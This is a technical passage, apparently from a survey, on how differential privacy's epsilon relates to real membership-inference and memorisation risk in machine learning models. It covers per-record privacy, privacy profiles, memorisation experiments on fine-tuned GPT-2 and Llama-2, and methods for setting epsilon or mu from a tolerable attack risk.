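Records that a model predicts poorly tend to get weaker privacy protection. On every dataset Yu and colleagues tried, records with a higher error at the end of training had higher epsilons, and the correlation between epsilon and the logarithm of the error was above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the average epsilon for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. When they trained a model to classify gender from photographs of faces, the ethnic group with the lowest accuracy had an average epsilon 35.1% higher than the group with the highest. Membership-inference attacks showed the same disparity. In a model trained on hospital records,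 patients with unusual illnesses would probably have the weakest protection.

Yu and colleagues calculate these individual values for a given sequence of intermediate models, but that sequence is random and depends partly on the record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Gradients Look Alike* that the result is weaker than a true per-instance guarantee. They prove a composition theorem that doesn't treat the sequence as given. It bounds the total privacy loss by a kind of average over the models that training might produce at each step, which the team can estimate by training several times. An intermediate model that would reveal a lot about the record adds little to the total if training rarely produces it.

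With this stricter method, Thudi and colleagues still found that many records in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lose much less privacy than the accountant's bound. For some, the loss is less than a tenth of the bound. Most of the improvement over the bound comes in the second half of training, and it is larger for records that the model classifies correctly. For some records, more noise did not increase privacy, presumably because a noisier model takes longer to fit them and their gradients stay large.

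The accountant's bound still holds, and attacks can match it for specially chosen datasets and models. Records differ in how far they are from that extreme, but a team can't simply measure the distance and advertise the smaller epsilon, because individual epsilons depend on private data and publishing them would leak information. Yu and colleagues suggest telling each person only their own value, or publishing averages with noise added. In their tests, noisy statistics with an epsilon of 0.1 came within about 1% of the true ones. Thudi and colleagues warn that if a team removes the most exposed records and trains again, the choice of training data would depend on the private records, and the original guarantee wouldn't cover it.

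### An attacker who knows almost everything

The proof for DP-SGD also covers an attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every training step, which is far more than a hospital reveals by releasing a finished model. Hayes and colleagues tested how much these gradients help an attacker reconstruct a training image. Both of their attackers know every image in the training set except one. The weaker attacker sees only the finished model. It trains many shadow models, each with a different candidate in place of the missing image, and then trains a separate network to predict the substituted image from a model's parameters. The stronger attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, subtracts the contributions of the known images, and searches for an image that would explain the remainder.

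Hayes and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The weaker attack failed at every reasonable privacy setting. The stronger one began to work at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. At large epsilons, its error was orders of magnitude smaller than the weaker attack's. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the complexity of the images.

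Some proofs give a smaller epsilon when only the finished model is released, but they usually require a training problem with a simple mathematical structure, which neural networks don't have, and many also change the algorithm. Hiding the intermediate steps of training probably improves privacy for an ordinary neural network, but this hasn't been proved.

Lowy and colleagues relax the other assumption, that the attacker knows every record but one. Their attacker has a list of 2n records and knows that the training set is a random half of it. The list might contain all the customers of a health insurer. The attacker knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know which other customers are in the data. An algorithm M satisfies practical membership privacy with parameter ε̃ if, for every record x on the list and every set S of outputs,

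e^(−ε̃) ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S given x ∈ D] / Pr[M(D) ∈ S given x ∉ D] ≤ e^ε̃

This is the version with a delta of zero. The inequality resembles the one for differential privacy, but the probabilities are also taken over the random choice of the training set D.

Lowy and colleagues prove two results about this definition. One is that ε̃ is never larger than the ordinary epsilon. If a training set contains x, swapping x for a record on the list that isn't in the set produces a neighbouring set, so differential privacy limits the ratio of any output's probabilities under the two sets to e^ε. The ratio in the new definition compares an average over all sets with x to an average over all sets without it, so it can't exceed the largest ratio between neighbours. It can be far smaller, because most pairs of neighbours are far from the worst case. If n is 1, there is nothing to average over and the two definitions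 agree.

The other result caps the success rate of any attacker of this kind at 1 / (1 + e^(−ε̃)), the usual formula with ε̃ in place of ε.

The main example is the exponential mechanism, a standard private method for choosing one item from a set of options. For some lists of records, the calculated ε̃ is only ε/75. With an epsilon of 7.5, an attacker who knew all the other records could be right 99.9% of the time. But ε̃ would be 0.1, so an attacker with only the list could be right at most 52.5% of the time.

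That example is among their more favourable results. They also ran simulations in which the mechanism chooses a central point for six numbers. With data from a standard bell curve, an ordinary epsilon of about 28.5 corresponded to an ε̃ of about 2.14. Lowy and colleagues call this a meaningful guarantee. It is meaningful compared with 28.5, but it still allows a success rate of 89%. As the records became more alike, ε̃ approached zero. A simulation of the Gaussian mechanism, which adds bell-curve noise to an average, used 100 records and kept ε̃ below 0.9, for a success rate of about 71%. That simulation used a delta of 0.01, or 1/n, and the usual advice is to keep delta well below 1/n.

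In one simulation, Lowy and colleagues created outliers by multiplying two records by 100. An attacker who knows that an outlier is in the data can subtract its influence and isolate the target's, so the ordinary epsilon stayed close to its worst case. But if the attacker doesn't know whether the outlier is there, its possible presence hides the other records. With a large clipping threshold, an ordinary epsilon of 10 then corresponded to an ε̃ of 0.123, which allows a success rate of at most 53%.

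These theorems explain why a large epsilon can defeat a poorly informed attacker, but they don't give an ε̃ for a neural network. DP-SGD combines thousands of noisy steps, and a privacy accountant can add up their losses under differential privacy. Losses under practical membership privacy can't be added this way, because each release can reveal more to the attacker about who is in the data. Lowy and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for differential privacy, and they prove that an algorithm can have an ε̃ of ln 2 but no finite epsilon.

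A team whose records are very similar may be able to use a larger epsilon, but this depends on who the attacker is. An insurer may know only that half of its customers attended a certain hospital, while a nurse on the ward may know nearly everyone treated there that month. The nurse is much closer to the attacker in the original definition of differential privacy.

### Privacy profiles that cross

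Two training runs on the same data can share an epsilon and still protect people differently, because a DP-SGD run has an epsilon for every delta. The privacy profile is the curve that gives the smallest delta that holds at each epsilon. A reported epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ is only one point on that curve.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plots the profiles of three simulated runs with 150, 500 and 2,000 steps. All three have the same sampling rate, and the longer runs use more noise per step so that every run has an epsilon of 4 at a delta of 10⁻⁶. The curves meet at that point and separate on either side. The 2,000-step run has the lowest epsilon of the three at smaller deltas and the highest at larger deltas.

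One way to understand the crossing is to compare rare, large leaks with frequent, moderate ones. A run with a few steps and little noise leaks a lot about a record if that record happens to enter the batches often, and almost nothing otherwise. A run with many noisy steps leaks a moderate amount nearly every time. An epsilon at a tiny delta mainly reflects the rare bad outcomes, so if the two runs have the same epsilon at that delta, the second can still leak more in a typical outcome.

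Training runs with the same epsilon and delta can differ in how well they protect against membership attacks. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, starting from a run with a sampling rate of 0.01, 500 steps and a noise multiplier of 0.54. They raised the sampling rate to as much as 0.9 and the number of steps to as much as 1,500, adjusting the noise to keep epsilon at 8 and delta at 10⁻⁵. For each run, they compared the lowest error rate that any membership attacker could achieve, across all prior beliefs the attacker might hold. In the worst case, the attacker's error rate was about 12 percentage points lower than against the original run.

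Hayes and colleagues had already found the same pattern in attacks that reconstruct records, where settings with the same epsilon can allow very different success rates. Kaissis and colleagues reanalysed one of their examples, in which every run has an epsilon of 4, and found that vulnerability rose almost linearly with their own measure, by 15% at the top of the range. The vulnerable runs had high sampling rates and many steps, which practitioners prefer because these settings give the most accurate model for a fixed epsilon.

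A single epsilon can also exaggerate the danger. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines a CIFAR-10 model trained with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Based on that pair alone, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% could have a true positive rate of more than 99.9%, but the full privacy profile limits the true positive rate to 61%. Some of the gap between the attacks that epsilon permits and those that researchers observe therefore comes from reporting a single epsilon-delta pair instead of the full profile.

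Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ (mu), from Gaussian differential privacy, instead of epsilon. The attacker's task is like deciding whether a single measurement came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A larger μ makes the curves easier to tell apart. Unlike epsilon, μ doesn't need a delta beside it. A mechanism with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than one with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, because its μ is 1.26 and the other's is 1.31.

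They find that μ describes nearly the whole profile of a DP-SGD run if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. If one number nearly fixes the whole profile, two runs in this range that agree at one point can't differ greatly elsewhere. Kaissis and colleagues started from a run with a noise multiplier of 0.54, well outside this range. Large differences between profiles are therefore probably a problem mainly for runs with little noise per step.

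### Same epsilon, different memories

Even a complete privacy profile doesn't reflect the learning rate, because the accountant's formula doesn't include it. The learning rate doesn't change what an attacker who sees every noisy gradient can learn, since it only determines what the training program does with those gradients. But it greatly affects how much someone can learn from the finished model alone. With a learning rate near zero, the model hardly moves from its starting point and reveals almost nothing about the data, yet its epsilon is unchanged.

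Hu and colleagues studied how much useful models with the same epsilon can differ. They took two families of language models already trained on public text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a smaller dataset with DP-SGD or a close variant.

One set of experiments used a small and a large version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on about 33,500 emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The secrets were 13 strings from the emails, such as signatures with telephone numbers. The other set used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. The secret in this set was each author's genre. One enlarged version of the dataset, TOFU-4, adds three paraphrases of every question and answer.

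They trained at epsilons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and set delta to 1/n^1.1. At each epsilon, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and recalculated the noise to keep epsilon fixed. This gave 23 configurations for the small GPT-2, 15 for the large one and 60 for each Llama-2 setting. They repeated the training with different random seeds. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the starting point, so a model couldn't score well on privacy by learning nothing.

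Memorisation in the Enron models was measured by dividing the length of a secret by the length of the shortest prompt found to make the model produce it. A high ratio means that the secret is largely stored in the model, since a short prompt is enough to produce it. A second test was whether the model completes a secret when given its first part. For TOFU, each model was asked what genre an author writes in, and the measure was the share of answers that contained the right genre.

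At an epsilon of 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models trained on TOFU-4 named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed little about them. These models had the same starting model, data, epsilon and delta. The random seed had much less effect than the training settings. The spread grew with model size, dataset size, epsilon and the number of times the data repeated each secret.

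Hu and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which settings matter most. The table shows how much the memorisation score changes when the logarithm of a setting increases by one and the other settings stay fixed. The two columns use different scores, so numbers can only be compared within a column.

| Setting | Small GPT-2 on Enron, epsilon 4 | Llama-2 7B on TOFU, epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|
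| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

Raising any of the six settings increased memorisation, and all six effects are statistically significant. The learning rate had the largest effect, although it is not an input to the privacy accountant's calculation. The regression uses 92 training runs for GPT-2 and 114 for Llama-2. A linear model describes how these settings interact only crudely, and Hu and colleagues treat the coefficients as a guide to direction and relative importance.

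Doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps leaves the total computation unchanged and should reduce memorisation, because the number of steps has a larger coefficient than batch size. A team keeping the product of batch size, steps and learning rate constant should prefer a low learning rate and more computation. Hu and colleagues used such rules to build a selection procedure, which consistently picked models with less memorisation than the most accurate model in the pool, the one teams usually choose. The standard advice to use large batches, many steps and a high learning rate improves accuracy at a fixed epsilon, but in this study it did so partly by letting the model memorise more.

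### Why an audit didn't explain the spread

The risks may differ because the models have different true privacy losses, all below the theoretical epsilon. Hu and colleagues tested this with a privacy audit. They planted test records, called canaries, in the training data and measured how well a trained model's error distinguished them from similar records left out of training. They converted the result into an empirical epsilon for each configuration.

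The audit's empirical epsilons varied between configurations, but their rank correlation with memorisation was only −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. They correlated much more strongly with the models' general performance, at −0.71. Hu and colleagues suspect that an audit based on a model's error partly measures how well the model has learned its task. The audit may also have been too weak to get near the true privacy loss, in which case the low correlation is little evidence about whether that loss explains the memorisation.

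A more basic problem is that epsilon doesn't limit the memorisation scores. The privacy unit in these experiments is a single training record, so for Enron the guarantee limits what one email can change. But the most common of the 13 secrets, a signature with telephone and fax numbers, appears in 925 emails, and even the rarest appears in 24. Removing any one of these emails would hardly affect whether the model learns the string. If each email has an epsilon of 8, simple addition gives a limit of 7,400 for all 925, which is so high that the model could reproduce the signature word for word without violating the guarantee.

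TOFU has the same problem on a smaller scale. Five question-and-answer pairs mention one invented author's genre, so TOFU-4 contains about 20 records that reveal it.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the discrepancy arose because they had averaged over secrets, whereas differential privacy concerns the worst case. The results were much the same when they scored each model on its most exposed secret, so averaging wasn't the cause. They conclude that differential privacy promises to hide whether a given record was in the data, which is different from what they measured. Their experiments therefore show that a team worried about repeated secrets can't judge the risk from a per-email epsilon, but not that the guarantee failed or that one model with an epsilon of 8 is much more open to membership inference than another. Protecting everything a person wrote would come closer to what most people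 expect, but it still wouldn't cover a telephone number that colleagues also quote in their own emails.

### A passed test doesn't certify a smaller epsilon

Risk can differ between configurations with the same epsilon, which makes it hard to turn test results into a rule. Suppose a regulator tests a model with an epsilon of 8, finds that it reveals acceptably little, and declares that any model with an epsilon of 8 or less is safe. This reasoning is sound for a simple mechanism that adds noise once to a fixed statistic. The amount of noise determines both epsilon and the risk, so a smaller epsilon always means more noise and less risk.

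With DP-SGD, many combinations of settings give the same epsilon, but their measured risks differ. A model that passed a privacy test at an epsilon of 4 may have been trained with a low learning rate and few steps. Another model trained at the same epsilon with a high learning rate and many steps might memorise more. This could easily happen by accident, because a team that lowers epsilon has to add noise and will usually retune the learning rate to recover accuracy.

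Hu and colleagues describe two ways to set a safer threshold. A regulator could test a wide range of configurations and choose an epsilon at which even the worst of them is acceptable. This requires many tests, and a new model or dataset would require new ones. Alternatively, the regulator could rely on a proven upper limit on the risk. No such limit is generally available for memorisation scores like those in the Enron experiments.

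At a fixed delta, a smaller epsilon lowers the highest true positive rate that any membership inference attack can reach at a given false positive rate, whatever the learning rate, batch size or data. A regulator could write that limit into a rule and apply it to every model with a small enough epsilon. A measured attack rate or memorisation score applies only to the configuration that produced it, so a team that changes its training settings has to run the test again, even if its epsilon has gone down.

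## Can epsilon be set from a tolerable risk without running an attack?

A team can choose epsilon by working backward from the limits on membership attacks. It decides how much risk to accept for the people in its data, then calculates the largest epsilon, or the least noise, that keeps the risk below that level. The calculation doesn't require a trained model or an attack, so the team can do it before training.

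The simplest method uses the fact that, when delta is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person was in the data by at most e^ε. Suppose an attacker is 10% sure that a certain patient was in a hospital's data, and the hospital would accept a rise to 25%. The odds would go from 1:9 to 1:3, a factor of 3, so epsilon can be at most ln 3, or about 1.1. If the attacker starts out only 1% sure, the same 25% limit allows a factor of 33 and an epsilon of about 3.5. The hospital can't know how sure the attacker is beforehand, so it needs a rule that works for many starting probabilities.

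### Limits on what an attacker may come to believe

An early method by Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough?*, covers the release of a single noisy statistic. In their example, a course has four students, who missed 1, 2, 3 and 10 days of school. One of them was on academic probation, and the school publishes the average number of absences of the other three, with noise added. The attacker knows every student's absences and wants to find out whom the school left out. Each student is equally likely at first, so the attacker starts with a probability of 1/4. The school wants the attacker to end up at most 1/3 sure of the right answer. Lee and Clifton derive the condition

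ε ≤ (Δf / Δv) × ln((n − 1)ρ / (1 − ρ))

Here n is the number of students and ρ is the highest acceptable probability. The term inside the logarithm is the factor by which the attacker's odds may rise, here 1.5. Δf is the statistic's sensitivity, the most that one record can change it, and Δv is the largest gap between the averages the school might be publishing. They range from 2 to 5, so Δv is 3. With a Δf of 17/6, epsilon can be at most 0.38.

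The same risk limit gives an epsilon of 0.34 for the students' average school year. For the median number of absences, a more exact calculation allows an epsilon of up to 2.77.

Epsilon varies this much because the formula effectively sets the amount of noise. The school draws its noise from a Laplace distribution with spread Δf/ε. Substituting the formula for ε makes the spread Δv divided by the logarithm, so Δf drops out. The possible medians are all 2 or 3 days, so a little noise is enough to hide which dataset is the true one. A single record can shift a median by up to 4 days, so this small amount of noise corresponds to a fairly large epsilon at the modest risk limit used for the averages.

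The method suits a school that can list every possible dataset, but a team training a neural network would have to work out how far apart the finished models could be, which is impractical. A fixed ceiling on the attacker's confidence also becomes lenient when there are many candidates. With 1,000 equally likely students, an attacker who reaches 1/3 confidence has multiplied their odds by about 500.

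Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, let an organisation set a different limit for each starting probability, and call the full set of limits a risk profile. In one of their examples, a healthcare provider wants to publish how many people in various demographic groups have a certain cancer. The provider doesn't mind if the counts make an attacker up to 10% sure that someone is among the patients. If the attacker ends up more than 10% sure, the provider will accept at most a tripling of the starting probability.

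If the attacker already knows the person's demographic details, the largest permissible epsilon is

ε = ln((1 − p) / (1/r − p))

where p is the starting probability and r is the largest ratio the provider allows between the final and starting probabilities. The table applies the formula to this risk profile.

| Starting probability | Highest final probability allowed | Largest epsilon |
|---|---|---|
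| 0.1% | 10% | 4.71 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.40 |
| 3.3% | 10% | 1.17 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.35 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.79 |
| 30% | 90% | 3.04 |

The provider has to use the smallest value, 1.17, because it doesn't know which attacker it will face. Its leniency towards low starting probabilities raises epsilon very little, since a ban on anything more than a tripling would have given ln 3, or 1.10. Considering only membership raises epsilon more. To also limit what attackers learn about the values in a person's record, the provider would have to halve 1.10 to 0.55, because changing a value amounts to removing one record and adding another.

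The calculation doesn't use the confidential data, so it doesn't consume the privacy budget. It assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else in the data don't depend on the target. This assumption can fail if the data include relatives, since one relative's diagnosis is evidence about another's.

### What taking part adds

Comparing beliefs before and after publication can count general knowledge as a privacy loss. If a study finds that smoking causes a disease, people will think every smoker is more likely to have it, including those who never took part. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, therefore compare two situations after publication, one in which a person took part and one in which they didn't.

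Their method starts from a ratio that describes the attacker before publication. It is the odds that a person has the disease if they took part, divided by the odds if they didn't. The organisation then decides how much the published results may multiply this ratio, and calls the highest acceptable factor B. The largest permissible epsilon is half the logarithm of B:

ε = ½ × ln B

In the illustrative profile, B is 2 when the starting ratio is 1, because an attacker at that ratio has learned nothing from participation and the organisation wants to keep it that way. B rises to at most 5 for larger starting ratios, since the attacker already has strong opinions, and to 10 for very small ones.

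Pathiraja and Reiter apply this profile to a genetic study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, about half of whom had the disease, compared with about 0.125% of the population. An attacker who knows both figures gives a participant even odds of having the disease and a non-participant odds of about 1:800, so the starting ratio is 800. B is then 5, and epsilon can be at most 0.805. A less informed attacker might assume a 50% chance for everyone. The starting ratio is then 1, so B is 2 and epsilon can be at most 0.347. The profile has no stricter point, so the epsilon for the study would be 0.347.

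At that epsilon, the published statistics can raise an attacker's confidence that a known participant has Crohn's disease from 50% to at most 67%. But learning that the person took part had already raised it from 0.125% to 50%. In a study like this, the list of participants reveals far more than the published statistics, and epsilon doesn't limit what an attacker learns from that list.

The risk can also be expressed in money. In *Differential Privacy*, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) propose paying participants for the harm they might suffer, such as a higher insurance premium. Taking part can multiply the probability of any outcome, and therefore a person's expected cost, by at most e^ε. Using this bound to set epsilon requires an estimate of the person's expected cost without taking part. If that cost is $10 and the study can pay each participant $5, then e^ε can be at most 1.5 and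 epsilon at most 0.41. At an epsilon of 8, the payment would be almost $30,000.

These methods all tend to give epsilon values far below those used for neural networks. Under the formula of Pathiraja and Reiter, an epsilon of 8 would require an organisation to tolerate a nearly nine-million-fold increase in the odds. The methods also assume that delta is zero, but the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD gives a finite epsilon only when delta is positive. A team that simply pairs one of these epsilon values with a small delta will often add much more noise than its risk limit requires.

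### One mechanism, two very different limits

The excess noise comes from describing Gaussian noise with a single epsilon and delta. Suppose a procedure adds Gaussian noise once to a statistic, with a standard deviation equal to the most that one record can change it. An attacker who knows all the other records then sees a draw from a bell curve centred on 0 if the target is absent and on 1 if the target is present. This procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1.

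The best attack labels the target a member if the measurement is above some threshold. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, because a measurement from the curve centred on 0 exceeds that value 1% of the time. A measurement from the curve centred on 1 exceeds it 9.2% of the time, so no attack can have a TPR above 9.2% at this FPR.

The same procedure satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 4.38 and a delta of 0.00001. Someone who sees only those two numbers would calculate e^4.38 × 1% and conclude that the TPR could be as high as 80%. That bound is valid but very loose, since the procedure also satisfies differential privacy with many other pairs of epsilon and delta.

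| Epsilon | Delta | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.38 | 0.00001 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 20% |
| 1.83 | 0.030 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 15% |

All four limits hold at once, so the strictest one applies. It comes from a delta of 0.03, which would look unacceptable in a report because a delta that large could allow a mechanism to publish people's records outright. Gaussian noise doesn't do that, but the (epsilon, delta) pair alone doesn't rule it out.

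The trade-off curve combines the limits from every pair. For each FPR, it gives the lowest false-negative rate that any attack can reach, which is 1 minus the highest TPR. The usual pair is less misleading at lower FPRs. At an FPR of 0.001%, it allows a TPR of up to 0.081%, compared with 0.055% for the trade-off curve.

The trade-off curve also limits how much an attack can change an attacker's beliefs. If the attack labels someone a member, the attacker's odds that the person is a member are multiplied by TPR/FPR. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) calculates the highest possible factor for several values of μ. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 patients from a town of 100,000 people, the procedure has μ = 1, and an attacker tests whether each resident is in the dataset.

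| FPR | Highest TPR/FPR | Non-patients flagged | Patients flagged, at most | Chance that a flagged person is a patient, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.24 | 990 | 92 | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 99 | 18 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 32.7 | 10 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 54.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 36% |

Before the attack, the chance was 1% for everyone. The attacker can flag many people with little confidence, or very few with more. The first row matters most for an insurer that wants to reject probable patients in bulk, and the last row for a blackmailer who needs only one reliable name.

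### Choosing the noise directly

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use the trade-off curve to choose the noise without fixing an epsilon first. A team using this method picks an FPR and the highest TPR it would tolerate at that FPR. Software then searches for the smallest noise multiplier that satisfies the limit.

At each step of the search, the accountant computes the distribution of the privacy loss with and without the target record, for the worst-case pair of neighbouring datasets. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best attack labels the target a member when the privacy loss exceeds a threshold. The software finds the threshold that gives the chosen FPR, then computes how often the loss exceeds it when the record is present, which is the highest possible TPR. If this TPR is below the team's limit, the software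 tries less noise, and if it is above the limit, the software tries more. One evaluation takes about half a second, and the whole search takes about a minute for a training run with 10,000 steps.

Suppose a team adds Gaussian noise once and will accept a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1%. If it works from a single (epsilon, delta) pair with a delta of 0.00001, it needs an epsilon of 2.3 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1.76 times the sensitivity. The trade-off curve shows that 0.96 times is enough, so the team can cut the noise by almost half and still meet its limit, although the epsilon it reports at the same delta will double to about 4.6.

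Kulynych and colleagues simulated 10,000 steps of DP-SGD with a sampling rate of 0.001. Their method reduced the noise by up to half for FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. They also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to classify the sentiment of short texts, and compared its accuracy under each way of calculating risk. In one case, their method made the model 18.3 percentage points more accurate at the same limit on the TPR. The accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 also improved.

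These gains apply only to a team that would otherwise have derived its attack risk from a single epsilon and delta. The training algorithm is unchanged, and the model trained with less noise is less private than the one it replaces. The team recovers the accuracy it had been giving up for more protection than its target required. A team that must meet an epsilon of 2.3 for another reason, such as a contract, can't use the lower noise.

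The team also has to choose the FPR and TPR. Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether a 5% FPR, the customary threshold for false positives in science, would satisfy data protection law. They also warn against using the method alone for procedures that can fail catastrophically, for example by occasionally publishing a whole record. Such procedures also need a delta well below 1/n. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way.

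### Why an average is a dangerous target

Kulynych and colleagues advise against calibrating the noise to an attack's overall success rate, or equivalently to the membership advantage, TPR − FPR. Doing so reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5 in their simulations, more than calibrating to a TPR did, but the extra reduction can come from weaker protection at low FPRs.

Suppose a team wants to keep the advantage at or below 0.5, which corresponds to a success rate of 75%. The standard formula, with a negligible delta, gives e^ε = 3. This guarantee also limits the TPR to 30% at an FPR of 10%. If the team required only that TPR − FPR never exceed 0.5, the TPR at that FPR could reach 60%.

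The 30-point increase is the worst case over all possible procedures. With Gaussian noise calibrated to the same advantage, the TPR could be 53% at an FPR of 10%, and 16% at an FPR of 1%, compared with the 3% that the standard guarantee allows at that FPR. An attacker who wants a few reliable identifications therefore benefits a lot, even though the advantage is still within the limit.

The area under the ROC curve, which summarizes how well a test separates two groups across all thresholds, has a similar weakness. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that sometimes publishes a randomly chosen record. This exposes some people completely, but in a large dataset the area stays close to that of random guessing.

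### Gaussian differential privacy as a common scale

A team that has computed a trade-off curve still needs a short way to report it. Gomez and colleagues recommend using the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never overstates the privacy shown by the true curve, so any limit on attack success calculated from this μ is valid. The team also measures how closely the two curves match, using a metric called regret. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the highest possible membership advantage by at most 2 percentage points.

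They examined the trade-off curve of a CIFAR-10 model with an epsilon of 8 and found a μ of 1.57, with a regret of about 0.001. This μ limits the TPR to 22% at an FPR of 1%. For the algorithm that protects the 2020 US census, they calculate a μ of 2.70, which allows a TPR of up to 65% at the same FPR.

A published epsilon and delta aren't enough to calculate μ. Some procedures that satisfy a given pair have no finite μ, so a reader also needs to know the type of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Gaussian differential privacy also describes some simple methods poorly. For example, it greatly overstates the risk of randomised response at low false positive rates.

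Kulynych and Honkela address the harder problem of choosing μ. They start from an epsilon with a delta of zero, for which guidelines already exist, and find the μ that allows the same ratio of TPR to FPR. An epsilon of 1 allows a ratio of 2.72. Matching that ratio requires a μ of 0.40 at an FPR of 1% and 0.23 at an FPR of 0.001%. After doing the same for other measures of risk, they recommend dividing epsilon by 5 to get μ as a cautious general rule, or by 3 if rare events don't matter.

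The cautious rule converts the strictest tier in *How to DP-fy ML*, an epsilon of up to 1, to a μ of up to 0.2. This limit rests only on the judgement behind the original guideline. It is also demanding for neural networks. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, which is above the limit. Even at this weaker privacy level, models trained from scratch were 56.8% accurate in the CIFAR-10 results that Gomez and colleagues cite, compared with 81.4% at an epsilon of 8.

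Trade-off curves and μ correct the exaggerated risk estimate that a single epsilon gives, but like epsilon they don't account for the records or the learning rate. A 9.2% limit on TPR is therefore for the worst dataset and the best-informed attacker, and the real risk for a particular hospital may be far lower.

### A guarantee that depends on the data

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy takes the data into account. It assumes that the training set is a random draw from a known distribution, measures how much the output changes from one draw to another, and adds noise in proportion, so a stable output needs little noise. Differential privacy allows this reduction in noise only if someone proves that the output is stable for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

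Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) apply the idea in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* to a service that answers queries without releasing its model. They create 128 overlapping training sets from a pool of records. Each set contains about half the pool, and every record is in exactly 64 sets. They train a model on each set and secretly pick one model to answer queries. The attacker may know the pool, all 128 sets and the training algorithm, but not which set the chosen model was trained on. Before seeing any answers, the attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a given record is in that set.

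When a user submits a picture, all 128 models classify it. The service takes the secret model's answer, adds noise that depends on how much the models disagree, and returns the class with the highest noisy score. If all the models agree, the answer reveals nothing about which one is secret, so the service adds no noise. If they disagree and the privacy budget is tiny, the noise outweighs the secret model's answer, and the service picks almost at random from the classes the models chose.

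The budget limits the mutual information between the answers and the secret set, which is the average amount the answers reveal about it. An attacker can choose later questions in light of earlier answers, so the service keeps track of how likely each of the 128 sets now looks to the attacker and recalculates the noise every time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets for the individual queries. For a small total B, the attack success rate can be at most about

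0.5 + √(B / 2)

With a budget of 2⁻³² per query, a million queries use about 0.00023 in total, which limits the success rate to 51.08%. The table shows the accuracy at this budget.

| Dataset | Trained on the whole pool, no noise | Trained on half the pool, no noise | Half the pool, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes of pictures | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes of pictures | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
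| AG News, 4 classes of articles | 91.61% | 90.44% | 79.25% |
| IMDb, positive or negative reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 72.32% as the best accuracy for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 without public data. The budget is the same in every row, but the loss of accuracy depends on how stable the predictions are. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the predictions of models trained on it differ more often and the service has to add more noise.

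To achieve this, the service leaves out half the records, runs 128 models for every query, and must stop when the total budget runs out. It also can't release the secret model. Zhu and colleagues get around the last two restrictions by using the service to label 210,000 public pictures and training a new model on the labels that pass a confidence test. The new model was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, can answer any number of queries, and has a success rate limit of 50.49%. This requires a large collection of suitable public pictures, which a hospital may not have for its scans.

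Zhu and colleagues equate the 51.08% limit with an epsilon of 0.04, but the two guarantees match only in the overall attack success rate they allow. At an FPR of 0.001%, an epsilon of 0.04 with a delta of 0.00001 limits the TPR to about 0.002%. A mutual information limit of 0.00023 would by itself allow a TPR of about 0.07%, which is 35 times as high. Membership advantage is a risky target for calibration for the same reason.

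The assumed distribution also determines what the service protects. The service hides which half of the pool the secret model was trained on, but it assumes the attacker already knows the pool. If everyone in the pool has the same rare disease, hiding which half the hospital used doesn't hide anyone's diagnosis.

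## How is attack success measured on a particular model?

To find out how well an existing attack works on a particular model, a team has to run it and count its successes. A privacy audit does this with records that the auditor already knows were or weren't in the training data, then converts the result into an empirical epsilon, a lower bound on the privacy loss. Limits calculated from epsilon or a trade-off curve, by contrast, cover every attack, including ones nobody has tried.

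### What the attacker can see and plant

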